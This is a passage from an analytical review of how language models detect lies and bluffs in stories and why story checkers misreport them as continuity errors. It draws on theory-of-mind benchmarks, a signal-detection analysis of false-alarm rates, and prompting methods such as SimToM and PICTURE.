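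The published stories were probably in the models' training data, so a model might have remembered the answers. To check this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic but different content. No model did significantly better on the old stories than on the new ones, so the models probably had not memorised the answers. A model could still have learned the general pattern of a Strange Story, in which somebody says something odd and a question follows about why.

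Later models also do well. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task in Chinese and English. Seven of these tasks involve non-literal speech, such as lies, white lies, jokes and sarcasm. Most scores on these seven were between 80% and 95%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions, which may have made them easier for language models, although human annotators checked the answers.

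Models did worse on some simpler tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on stories about hidden emotions but only 62% on a task about what characters know and do based on what they have seen. Understanding Halvor requires both abilities, because his motive makes sense only if the reader remembers what the troll doesn't know.

### What the question gives away

A model could earn these scores and still make the mistake about Halvor, because the test questions supply much of what it would otherwise have to infer. In one CogToM item, Jianguo returns a novel dirty and says his dog did it. The text adds that "in reality" he splashed water on it himself. The question is "Why does Jianguo say that?", and two of the four possible answers begin with "Jianguo lied".

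To answer this question, a model only has to choose between the candidate reasons listed in the options. The question already points to the suspicious sentence, so the model doesn't have to find it, notice that it is only something a character said, or work out that it is false. The word "why" also implies that Jianguo had a reason for saying it.

The original double-bluff story gives similar help by stating that the captors expect a lie and that the prisoner "will not let them find his tanks", so the reader doesn't have to infer the second-order belief or the motive. One of CogToM's questions about its version of the story is why the prisoner answered truthfully. The tale about Halvor includes no such statements, and a request for continuity errors doesn't mention him.

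Another test by Strachan and colleagues, on faux pas, shows how much the wording of a question can matter. A faux pas here is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know something. In one story, Lisa visits Jill, who has just bought new curtains, and says that they are horrible and that she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 understood that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story, and it scored well below people on such questions. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly for every story.

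A model could have passed this second version by always answering that the speaker didn't know. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote variants in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and GPT-4 changed its answers accordingly. It could evidently infer what Lisa knew, but it didn't commit to that inference when asked the original question. The researchers suggest that GPT models may be able to make such inferences but "do not compute these inferences spontaneously". That would also explain how a model could pass the Strange Stories and still misread Halvor.

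A question can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When the researchers asked whether anybody in the story had said something they shouldn't have, LLaMA2-70B always answered yes, even for versions without a faux pas. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 71% of the neutral versions, compared with 19% for people and 15% for GPT-4. A request to identify continuity errors is just as suggestive because it implies there may be errors to find.

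### White lies with the truth left out

In the Strange Stories, the reader usually learns the truth before the character lies. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the text states less of the truth. Their benchmark, *TactfulToM*, has 100 conversations, averaging about 33 turns, in which somebody tells a white lie. They built each conversation from a lie, the real reason for it and, in most cases, the truth.

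The four roles in a conversation differ in how much they know. The liar and an accomplice know everything, an observer knows the truth but not the real reason for the lie, and the target hears only the lie. Their knowledge stays separate because characters leave the conversation to make a phone call or submit some papers, and the others talk while they are away.

In one conversation, four friends are planning a cooking night. While Pearl and Donyae are away, Jamey tells Marithza that he prefers casual restaurants and that upscale ones are expensive. Pearl comes back and suggests trying a new Italian restaurant at the weekend. Jamey says it sounds amazing but that he has to work. According to the benchmark, he is lying so that Pearl won't feel bad about choosing an expensive restaurant.

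The conversations have three levels of difficulty, depending on how openly they state the truth. Suppose that somebody turns down an invitation by claiming to have a reservation that evening:

- At level 1, the conversation contradicts the lie. The speaker has no reservation.
- At level 2, it makes the lie doubtful without contradicting it. The speaker hasn't decided what to do that evening.
- At level 3, it doesn't state the truth at all, so the reader has only the real reason to go on.

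Two of the questions, taken from Happé's test, ask whether the statement was true and why the speaker made it. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two of the better models in the study, answering multiple-choice questions after step-by-step reasoning.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: was it true? | 79% | 70% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3: was it true? | 79% | 52% | 35% |
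| GPT-4o: why say it? | 56% | 59% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3: why say it? | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Both models recognised fewer lies when the truth was no longer stated, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell by more than half. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are good at detecting lies through explicit contradictions but have trouble inferring them from a motive.

The percentages imply only 34, 27 and 23 conversations at the three levels, so the exact figures are uncertain. Level 3 is also hard because Jamey might really have to work that weekend. Nobody in the conversation says otherwise, so a careful reader could fairly answer that there is no way to tell. People recognised 92% of the lies in a sample of 15 conversations, but Liu and colleagues don't break that score down by level. Some of the models' decline may therefore be due to weaker evidence, which would make the task harder for people too.

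At level 3, DeepSeek-V3 recognised the lie in eight of 23 conversations but chose the right motive in 15. So in at least seven conversations, it chose a kind reason for a lie it hadn't recognised. It probably did so because the question and its list of possible motives suggested the answer, not because it noticed a false statement and looked for a motive.

When Liu and colleagues removed the options and asked for a one-sentence answer, DeepSeek-V3's overall score on motives fell from 75% to between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method, and GPT-4o's fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because the researchers scored each free answer by finding the multiple-choice option closest to it, and a good explanation in unusual words could easily match the wrong one. With four options, as in the published example, random matching would give 25%, which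 is close to these scores. The researchers also didn't ask people for free answers. Still, three scoring methods showed a large drop for every model compared, so it is hard to trust the multiple-choice scores as a measure of what a model would work out on its own.

How often DeepSeek-V3 recognised a lie also depended on the lie's subject. It recognised eight of nine lies that protect a child's imagination, such as the claim that Santa is real, but only 16 of 36 excuses for avoiding a social occasion. It can recognise a lie about Santa from general knowledge, without following the conversation, but to recognise Jamey's excuse it has to connect his remark about expensive restaurants with Pearl's choice of one.

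Models had even more trouble working out which characters could recognise a lie. People listed the right characters 91% of the time. At level 1, GPT-4o did so 9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 26%. The task is strict because an answer with one name missing counts as wrong, but both models did much better when asked directly what one character thought another believed. As with explicit and applied theory of mind, they could often describe a character's beliefs without using them.

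Extra reasoning gave no consistent benefit. DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than DeepSeek-V3 on most kinds of question, while OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, did worse than GPT-4o. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. White lies also differ from Halvor's lie in motive, since Jamey wants to be kind to Pearl and Halvor wants to keep the trolls out of his house. One of these motives might be easier for chatbots to recognise, but TactfulToM can't show which.

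### True statements by dishonest writers

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a true statement as proof of honesty. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines deception by what the writer believes, so a true statement counts as deceptive if the writer thinks it is false.

The researchers asked people to write arguments for a given statement in German or English, and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief. The researchers then tested whether language models and other programs could tell the honest arguments from the deceptive ones.

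The programs did little better than chance, although some of them had done well on earlier collections of deceptive texts. Language models, including larger ones, labelled most arguments honest. Telling them to reason step by step reversed this bias, making them too ready to label the same arguments deceptive.

The low accuracy is weak evidence of whether models can understand a liar. Velutharambath and colleagues found almost no link between deception and the linguistic features that earlier researchers had treated as signs of it, such as fewer first-person pronouns or less detail. A short argument by a stranger may not contain enough information to tell whether it is deceptive. People are also poor at detecting lies, and tend to assume that others are honest. A story provides much more information, including what the speaker knows, who is listening and what the speaker stands to gain.

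In their explanations, the models repeatedly treated factual correctness as a sign that the writer was honest. They also treated personal opinions as a sign of honesty, though a dishonest writer can easily invent one. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but these explanations fit the bias towards labelling texts honest. A model that reasoned this way would also judge the captured soldier to be honest, because the tanks really are in the mountains.

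### Contradiction as a cue

These results suggest that models may rely mainly on contradiction to detect that something is wrong with a statement, although none of the studies tested this directly. In TactfulToM, models recognised lies best when the conversation or general knowledge contradicted them. In the arguments that Velutharambath and colleagues collected, models treated agreement with the facts as a sign of honesty. In the Dovrefell tale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that Halvor's claim conflicted with the traveller's ownership of the bear.

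A contradiction alone doesn't show what caused it, however. A model that detects one without inferring a motive may adopt whatever cause the question implies. Given the same two conflicting passages, a model asked why Halvor said that he had seven kittens would probably answer that he was lying to scare off the trolls. If asked to find continuity errors, it would answer that the author had forgotten who owned the bear.

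This interpretation would explain how a model can score above 80% on questions about lies and still report a lie as an error. It also fits the case of the merchant who broke his promise. On this reading, GPT-4o detected the conflict between his generous offer and his later behaviour, and treated it as an error because the prompt asked for errors.

There is some evidence against this. Three newer models recognised Agatha's lie about being a witch while checking her story for errors, and GPT-5 attributed a motive to her. So at least some models can look for a motive when the question doesn't mention one, though Agatha's lie is easier to spot than Halvor's.

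The decline in TactfulToM also has a simpler explanation. Any reader, even one who cares a great deal about motives, would recognise a lie more easily when the text states the truth. To test the interpretation properly, researchers would need stories in which a character deceives someone without saying anything false.

CogToM has stories like this. In one, a tycoon called Mr Zhao has suffered huge business losses and is about to bid for a valuable piece of land. The night before, he invites his competitors to dinner and complains about his failures at such length that they think his bid is hopeless. Unlike Halvor, who pretends to be strong, Mr Zhao draws attention to a real weakness. His complaints don't contradict anything in the story, so a model can't explain them by finding a false statement. But one of the answer options states that he wants his competitors to "relax their vigilance",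 so a model that chooses it may have recognised the trick only after reading that option.

A better experiment would ask models why the character spoke and whether the story contains a continuity error, and let them answer freely. Each story would have one version that states the truth and another that leaves the reader to infer it. If models rely on contradiction, they should report more lies and more continuity errors when the story states the truth. They should also report few errors in double bluffs, but have trouble explaining why the prisoner told the truth. A model that inferred motives would explain the prisoner's about as well as Anna's in the vase story, and stating the truth about Halvor's bear wouldn't make it more likely to report a continuity error.

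## Deciding whether a mismatch is an error

After finding a mismatch, a checker still has to decide whether the author made a mistake. Failures at this step alone could explain the misread bluffs. A model might infer well enough what Halvor knows and wants, and still report an error because it reports errors too readily in every kind of story.

Some of the false reports that Ahuja and colleagues printed fit this explanation, because they don't involve a lie. In *Sleeping Beauty*, a countryman tells the prince about the princess in the castle. He heard the story some fifty years ago from his father, who had heard it from the countryman's grandfather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier called this impossible because the princess had been asleep for a hundred years, but the grandfather could easily have remembered events from fifty years before the father told the story.

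A model that over-reports errors should often flag them in consistent stories, whether or not a character lies. The unaltered stories in FlawedFictions show how often this happens.

### False alarms in sound stories

In the table, the hit rate is the share of flawed stories in which a model or person reported an error. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound stories in which they reported one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

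| | Accuracy | Localisation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

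Ahuja and colleagues published precision and recall (another name for the hit rate), and the false-alarm rate follows from these. With equal numbers of sound and flawed stories,

> false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.73. It therefore reported an error in about 172 of the 207 flawed stories. These made up 73% of its roughly 236 reports, and the other 64 were about sound stories. That is about 0.31 false reports per flawed story (0.83 × 0.27 / 0.73).

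Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the students were equally accurate. The model raised false alarms about two and a half times as often as the students, but it also caught more of the real errors. o1 flagged only about four sound stories but missed more than half of the flawed ones. GPT-4-turbo reported almost no errors and still got a better localisation score than GPT-4o, because a checker earns half of the available marks by not flagging sound stories.

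The hit rates also include some false reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error in 83% of the flawed stories but located the planted one in 64%. In the other 19%, or about 39 stories, it pointed to something else. With the verifier, this gap is 12 percentage points, or about 25 stories, including Halvor's. Some of these reports may not be misreadings, because a reader can notice the right problem but quote the wrong sentence. The students' scores imply a gap of about 16 points.

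### A low threshold or poor discrimination

Claude 3.5 Sonnet might raise more false alarms than the students because it is worse at telling sound stories from flawed ones, or because it needs less evidence to report an error. Signal detection theory, used in psychology to study perception and memory, separates these two causes. It assumes that a checker feels some level of suspicion about each story and reports an error when that level passes a threshold. Flawed stories arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound stories arouse more than some flawed ones, so lowering the threshold catches more errors and also raises more false alarms. If a checker is better at telling the two kinds of story apart, their suspicion levels overlap less, and it can catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

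*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the standard formulas to models that refuse unsafe requests. They work equally well for reports of story errors:

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
>
> c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 for a checker that flags sound and flawed stories equally often. A negative threshold, c, means that the checker reports errors readily.

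For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, z(0.83) is about 0.95 and z(0.31) is about −0.50, so d′ is 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 and c is −½ × 0.45, or about −0.23.

| | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.45 | −0.23 |
| English students | 1.53 | 0.41 |
| o1, medium effort | 1.85 | 1.13 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished sound stories from flawed ones about as well as the students did, but it reported errors when it was less suspicious than they were. This is the best evidence for the idea that it misread Halvor because it was too ready to report errors.

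The evidence is weaker than the precision of the d′ values suggests. Misreadings such as the one about Halvor count as hits, which raises d′. The high d′ for o1 is based on about four false alarms, and it would fall to about 1.6 if there were eight.

The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among sound stories as among flawed ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found that the corresponding assumption failed for all of them. The variances differed in a way that makes d′ too high for strict checkers. If the variances for story checkers were as unequal as those for the instruction-trained models in that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be better than o1 at telling flawed stories from sound ones.

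*Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that a model's threshold depends on both the model and the prompt. In the study, models judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while the models' ability to tell AI texts from others stayed roughly the same. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer with either prompt.

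An instruction can also make a model invent errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found one language error in a text when the prompt didn't suggest a number. When told to expect six, it reported exactly six, but the additions were trivial or not errors at all, such as the spacing before a full stop. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported only two errors in a text it was told had five. The default prompt in FlawedFictions asks for errors but doesn't suggest a number.

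### Opposite thresholds in newer models

Yang and colleagues published separate results for sound and flawed stories in their detection task. The planted errors in the flawed stories are characters acting on knowledge they can't have. The table also includes d′ and c, calculated from those results.

| | Sound stories accepted | Flawed stories caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 86% | 0.5 | −0.8 |
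| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 27% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 48% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 10% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Humans | 82% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro reported errors in 72% of stories that had none, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 7% but missed most of the real errors. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, and neither was good at telling flawed stories from sound ones.

GPT-4o reported errors in 31% of the error-free stories in FlawedFictions but in only 8% of these stories. The stories and prompts differ, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but it shows that GPT-4o does not always over-report errors.

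The two studies also suggest different explanations for the models' mistakes. On the general continuity errors in FlawedFictions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told errors from non-errors as well as people did, and differed mainly in its threshold for calling something an error. On errors about characters' knowledge, every model was worse than people at telling the two apart. The second result is probably more relevant to bluffs, because they depend on what characters know. A stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms for some models, but it would not have helped them work out what a character could know. This comparison is tentative because few people took either test.

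### Does over-reporting explain the bluffs?

A model that reports too many errors is more likely to misread a bluff as one, even if it finds lies no harder to interpret than the rest of a story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error in nearly a third of the stories that had none, and folk tales contain many liars, so some of its false reports would concern lies by chance. GPT-4o raised a false alarm of this kind when it flagged the merchant's broken promise as an error.

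However, a low threshold doesn't explain why a model flags a particular passage. A checker should rate Halvor's answer as less likely to be an error once it recognises that he has a reason to lie. If it misses the reason, its estimate stays high, and even a fairly strict threshold may not prevent a report. A low threshold and a poor understanding of the character can therefore both contribute to the same mistake.

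Models may over-report errors in general, or they may have particular trouble with deception. To find out which, researchers could label the sound stories in which a character lies and compare the false-alarm rate on those stories with the rate on other sound stories. The comparison stories should contain a mismatch with another innocent explanation, such as an honest mistake, because a story with nothing suspicious gives a model less to report. If models simply over-report, the two rates should be similar. If they have particular trouble with deception, the stories with liars should draw more false alarms, and those false alarms should be about the lies. FlawedFictions has only 207 sound stories, so labelling them would not take long.

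One experiment by Ahuja and colleagues comes close to testing the last step alone. They asked GPT-4o to add context to each flawed story to resolve the error, then used these repaired stories as the error-free half of the benchmark. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse than on the original version. The flawed half was the same in both versions, so the models must have raised more false alarms on the repaired stories. They apparently kept reporting mismatches that the text had explained. But nobody checked whether the repairs worked, so some of the reports may have been right.

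### What people made of the false alarms

An old story can contain a real error that nobody planted. To find out how often this had happened, Ahuja and colleagues showed annotators some of the errors that models had reported in supposedly sound stories and asked whether each one was legitimate. An error counted as legitimate only if a majority of the annotators agreed.

| | False alarms reviewed | Upheld by people |
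|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 2 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 3 (8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 8 (22%) |
| o3-mini | 17 | 4 (23%) |

Most of the reports were therefore wrong by human standards too. Ahuja and colleagues excluded the upheld cases before calculating the final scores, so these genuine errors do not inflate the false-alarm rates.

The differences between models are less certain, since the two highest percentages come from only eight and four upheld reports. The annotators also judged errors that a model had pointed out and explained. They might not have noticed the same problems by themselves, and the explanations could have convinced a few of them.

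### Longer stories

FlawedFictions has a second set of 200 fairy tales, which average about 2,700 words each, nearly four times the length of those in the first set. All the models did worse on the longer stories. The best localisation score was o1's 0.53, barely above the 0.51 that a checker would get by never reporting an error. GPT-4-turbo also scored 0.53 when it reasoned step by step, although it reported an error in only 6% of the flawed stories.

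The table compares the two sets. The long set has 97 flawed and 103 sound stories, so its false-alarm rates need an extra factor of 97/103 in the formula.

| | Short: hit rate | Short: false alarms | Long: hit rate | Long: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
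| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hit rate fell only slightly, but its false-alarm rate doubled. Its d′ dropped from about 1.5 to 0.4, so the main change was in discrimination. The threshold for o1 stayed strict, but its discrimination still fell by more than half.

One likely reason is that a story nearly four times as long has about 14 times as many pairs of sentences to misjudge. A longer story also has more room for characters to lie, make mistakes and do things that the narrator leaves out.

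The sets differ in genre as well as length, since the long one consists entirely of fairy tales and the short one also includes myths, legends and historical fiction. But within the short set, longer stories also had significantly lower localisation scores for 13 of 14 models, although the correlations were weak, between −0.1 and −0.2.

### Longer reasoning

More reasoning did little for o1's localisation score, which was 0.65 at low and medium effort and 0.64 at high effort. This is some evidence against the idea that models misjudge mismatches because they answer too quickly.

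More reasoning mainly lowered o3-mini's threshold for reporting an error. On the short stories, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased its hit rate from 0.17 to 0.57 and its false-alarm rate from 0.07 to 0.31. Its criterion (c) fell from 1.2 to 0.2, while its sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.5 to 0.7. At high effort, it used over 5,000 reasoning tokens per story on average, about five times the story's length, and more than half of its reports on flawed stories pointed to the wrong passage.

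On long stories, o3-mini at high effort reported an error in more of the sound stories than the flawed ones, about 93% compared with 84%. It located the planted error in only 6% of the flawed stories. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settle on a wrong hypothesis about a plot hole and stick to it. A model that keeps looking for a contradiction in a long fairy tale will probably find something that resembles one.

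Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. Its extended thinking mode reduced false alarms on short stories from 56% to 41% while still catching almost as many real errors, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with about a tenth as many tokens.

The results for newer models are also mixed. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5's detection accuracy was 59% at low effort and 58% at high effort. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 94% of sound stories and caught 27% of flawed ones, while the ordinary version accepted 68% and caught 50%. For this model, reasoning was associated with a stricter threshold for reporting an error, the opposite of the o3-mini result.

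### When checkers grade stories

These false alarms also matter outside the benchmark because researchers use the same kind of checker to grade stories written by language models. Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier to count how many stories contained a continuity error. It flagged 14% of the human-written originals in one comparison and 31% in another. Those figures are close to its false-alarm rates on error-free stories, about 15% for short stories and 31% for long ones, so most of the flagged originals probably had no error.

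The checker flagged between 27% and 53% of modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them, compared with 14% of the originals. For summaries, the lowest rate was 45%, compared with 31% for the originals. Some of the extra flags marked real errors. In one tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, then his brothers wake him and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out that his brothers woke him.

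The originals were a sensible control, because the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. But the control works only if a machine-written story is as likely as an original to cause a false alarm. For example, a summary might keep a lie but drop the remark that reveals the speaker's motive, which would give the checker less reason to accept the lie even though the story still made sense.

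ConStory-Bench, the benchmark of long machine-written stories by Li and colleagues, has a similar weakness. Models write stories from 2,000 prompts, most of them aiming for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and OpenAI's o4-mini looks for contradictions. Each model's main score is its error density:

> error density = errors reported / (words in the story / 10,000)

GPT-5 had the lowest density, at 0.113, and the highest was above 3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent contradictions are deliberate, as in a surprise ending, and that their method doesn't distinguish these from errors. A character's lie is another deliberate contradiction. The checker classifies each pair of passages as consistent or contradictory and has no category for a contradiction that the story explains.

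The checker was tested on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. Of its 622 reports, 550 were right, a precision of 0.88. Two professional novelists found far fewer of the errors. But every test story had planted errors, so the test couldn't measure how often the checker flags a story without errors. GPT-5's stories averaged only 0.09 reported errors each.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) tested the method on ordinary machine-written stories, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. People checked 36 stories for each of the benchmark's 19 types of error. They upheld four of the eight errors the judge had reported and found one it had missed. The four false reports were half of the judge's total, but only a small share of the more than 600 possible errors. The numbers are small, and the readers often disagreed. Two readers of the same story agreed on an error seven times, and another eleven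 times only one of them marked it.

When real errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong reports. If a share p of stories contains an error, the share of reports that are right is

> (p × hit rate) / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose that one published story in twenty has a continuity error. If the models flagged flawed and sound stories at the same rates as they did for short stories, only about 12% of the stories flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet would contain an error, compared with about half of those flagged by o1. In FlawedFictions, where half the stories are flawed, the figures are 73% and 96%.

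Recent models can catch most errors on some tasks while raising few false alarms. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of planted errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct calculations. Most of the planted errors were large, and checking a calculation doesn't require considering anyone's motives, so these results don't show how well the same models would judge a story.

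Error densities from different studies are hard to compare, even with the same judge. The writing system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* had a density of 0.185. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and counted the same types of error, but their lowest density for stories of about 10,000 words was 4.5, roughly 25 times as high. Different models wrote the stories from different selections of prompts, but a gap this large probably also reflects how each team ran the judge.

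Wan and Chen also found that in very long stories, the number of errors the judge reported grew much more slowly than the number of words. For an early version of their system, reported errors per word fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000, although the writing was no better. They therefore told the judge to read the whole story but report only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words. This makes stories of different lengths easier to compare, but the judge can still count a character's lie as an error.

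If a judge often mistakes a character's bluff for a factual inconsistency, a model could improve its score by writing stories in which no character lies. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. A low error density might mean that the model kept its facts consistent, but it might also be partly because its characters always told the truth.

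## What reduces the misreading

None of the researchers cited here tested a remedy on bluffs in particular. They tested ways to track what characters know, check a proposed error, or train a model to find plot holes, so their results are only indirect evidence that these methods would help with bluffs.

The first step, keeping speech apart from fact, has the least evidence. The model could list every claim with its speaker before looking for contradictions, but none of these studies tests that alone. *PICTURE* comes close with its prompt for conversations, which has the model work out which remarks each person heard. The model's notes include entries such as "Richard knows about Kobe's utterance", which record that Kobe said something without treating it as true. But the questions are about who heard what, so they don't show whether such notes help with liars.

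### Hiding what a character does not know

Researchers have done much more work on the second step, tracking what each character knows. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and her colleagues introduced SymbolicToM, which stores characters' beliefs as graphs and updates them as the story goes on. It automates much of what Bruce did by hand for the fox and the rooster.

SimToM, which Wilf and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two prompts. With the first, the model deletes every event that a given character doesn't know about, and with the second, it answers a question using only what is left. The secret fact is no longer in the text, so the model can't mistakenly assume that the character knows it.

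The weak point is the step that deletes events the character doesn't know about. In one test story, Liam is in a front yard with a radish in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. GPT-3.5 correctly deleted the move, but it also deleted the sentence about the crate, and then answered that Liam would look in the bottle. *PICTURE* reports that in a sample of 50 such questions, GPT-3.5 wrongly treated an event unknown to the character as known in 18% and a known event as unknown in 30%.

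Saxena and colleagues reran both methods on three open-weight models and four benchmarks. Among prompts without worked examples, SymbolicToM performed best in two of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and SimToM in one. The gains in those three cases were 5 to 6 percentage points. On SimpleToM, the benchmark with Mary's mouldy crisps, simply reminding the model of its own earlier answer worked better than both methods for all three models.

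Hiding events has a more basic drawback for a story checker. If a model reduces Halvor's tale to what the troll knows, the traveller disappears, leaving a story about a farmer with a fierce cat that later has kittens, which contains no contradiction. The checker would stop reporting the bluff as an error, but only because it could no longer detect that Halvor was bluffing. It would also miss a real error about the traveller.

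### Writing the ignorance down

*PICTURE* introduces a method of the same name that keeps the full story and has the model write down what the character doesn't know. The idea came from a preliminary test in which the researchers put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character had missed. Models became much better at questions about false beliefs and no worse at questions about true ones.

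In that test, the researchers supplied the information about who knew what, but with PICTURE the model has to produce it. The first prompt contains the story, the question and a request to think step by step and say which events the character does and does not know about. The second contains the model's notes but not the story, along with a request for a short answer.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on three benchmarks. BigToM has short everyday stories, ToMi has template stories like the one about the radish, and FANToM has conversations that people leave and rejoin.

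| | Default prompt | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, false beliefs | 88.6% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| BigToM, true beliefs | 95.8% | 92.2% | 98.1% |
| ToMi, false beliefs | 80.2% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| ToMi, true beliefs | 64.2% | 72.2% | 91.1% |
| FANToM, false beliefs | 52.5% | 79.6% | 91.5% |
| FANToM, true beliefs | 89.0% | 84.5% | 79.6% |

GPT-4o improved on both kinds of question in BigToM and ToMi. In the FANToM conversations, its score rose 39 points when a character had missed something and fell 9 points when the character had been there to hear it. The three other models in the main tests showed the same pattern. Part of the gain on conversations therefore came from answering more often that a character didn't know something.

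The wording of the request hardly mattered. GPT-3.5 scored between 82.3% and 83.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions across six versions of it. It still scored 76.7% when told to completely ignore what the character thinks, but only 57.8% when the request was replaced with a remark about the beautiful weather. GPT-3.5 seems to have needed little more than a mention of the character's thoughts, which fits the explanation that models can track what characters know but don't do it unprompted.

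### Halvor's answer in PICTURE's procedure

PICTURE takes one character and one question at a time. Suppose the character is the troll and the question is whether Halvor's answer contradicts the story. A correct set of notes would look something like this:

1. A traveller who is taking a white bear to the king of Denmark stays at Halvor's cottage. The troll does not know this.
2. The bear chases the trolls out of the house. The troll knows this, but he thinks the bear is a cat.
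3. The traveller moves on with his bear. The troll does not know this.
4. Halvor says that the cat is at home with seven kittens. The troll knows that Halvor said so.

These notes explain why the troll believes the answer, but they don't show that Halvor is lying. The model also needs notes on what Halvor knows, which is that the bear was the traveller's and that it isn't under his stove. Together, the two sets show that Halvor knows his claim is false and the troll doesn't, and they leave out only Halvor's motive.

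The published prompts for ToMi and FANToM would suit the tale poorly because they include a rule that a character who leaves a place no longer knows what happens there. Halvor left home before the trolls arrived, so by this rule he never learned about the chase and wouldn't know which cat the troll meant. The BigToM prompt doesn't have this rule and would work better.

The other difficulty is that the second prompt tells the model "You are [character's name]." A model answering as the troll would correctly find nothing wrong with Halvor's claim, but only because the troll has never heard of the traveller. A story checker would have to answer as a reader who has both sets of notes.

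The procedure also can't repair a mistake in the first step. A model might write, "Halvor's cat has seven kittens. The troll did not know this until Halvor told him." It would have tracked the troll's ignorance correctly but still taken Halvor's claim as true.

The method is also limited because it takes one character at a time, while Halvor chooses his lie to fit what he thinks the troll believes. *PICTURE* includes a review of 50 questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong with the method. In 40 of them, the notes were wrong about what the character knew. In the other 10, the notes left out a necessary step, often because the question involved one character's view of another. Still, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ToMi's second-order questions from 60.0% with the default prompt to 83.8%.

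A list of what Halvor knows doesn't include what he wants, so there is less reason to expect PICTURE to help with the third step. The nearest test is ToMBench, which has questions about intentions, desires and non-literal communication (usually lies, jokes and sarcasm). With PICTURE, GPT-3.5 improved from 62.7% to 65.9% on intentions, from 61.1% to 63.0% on desires and from 71.5% to 77.1% on non-literal communication. But it also scored 74.8% on non-literal communication with a general instruction to make a plan and follow it.

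A more direct remedy for this step would be to ask what the speaker of each false statement gains if the hearer believes it. Models answer such questions well in the Strange Stories, but a story checker would first have to find the statement to ask about.

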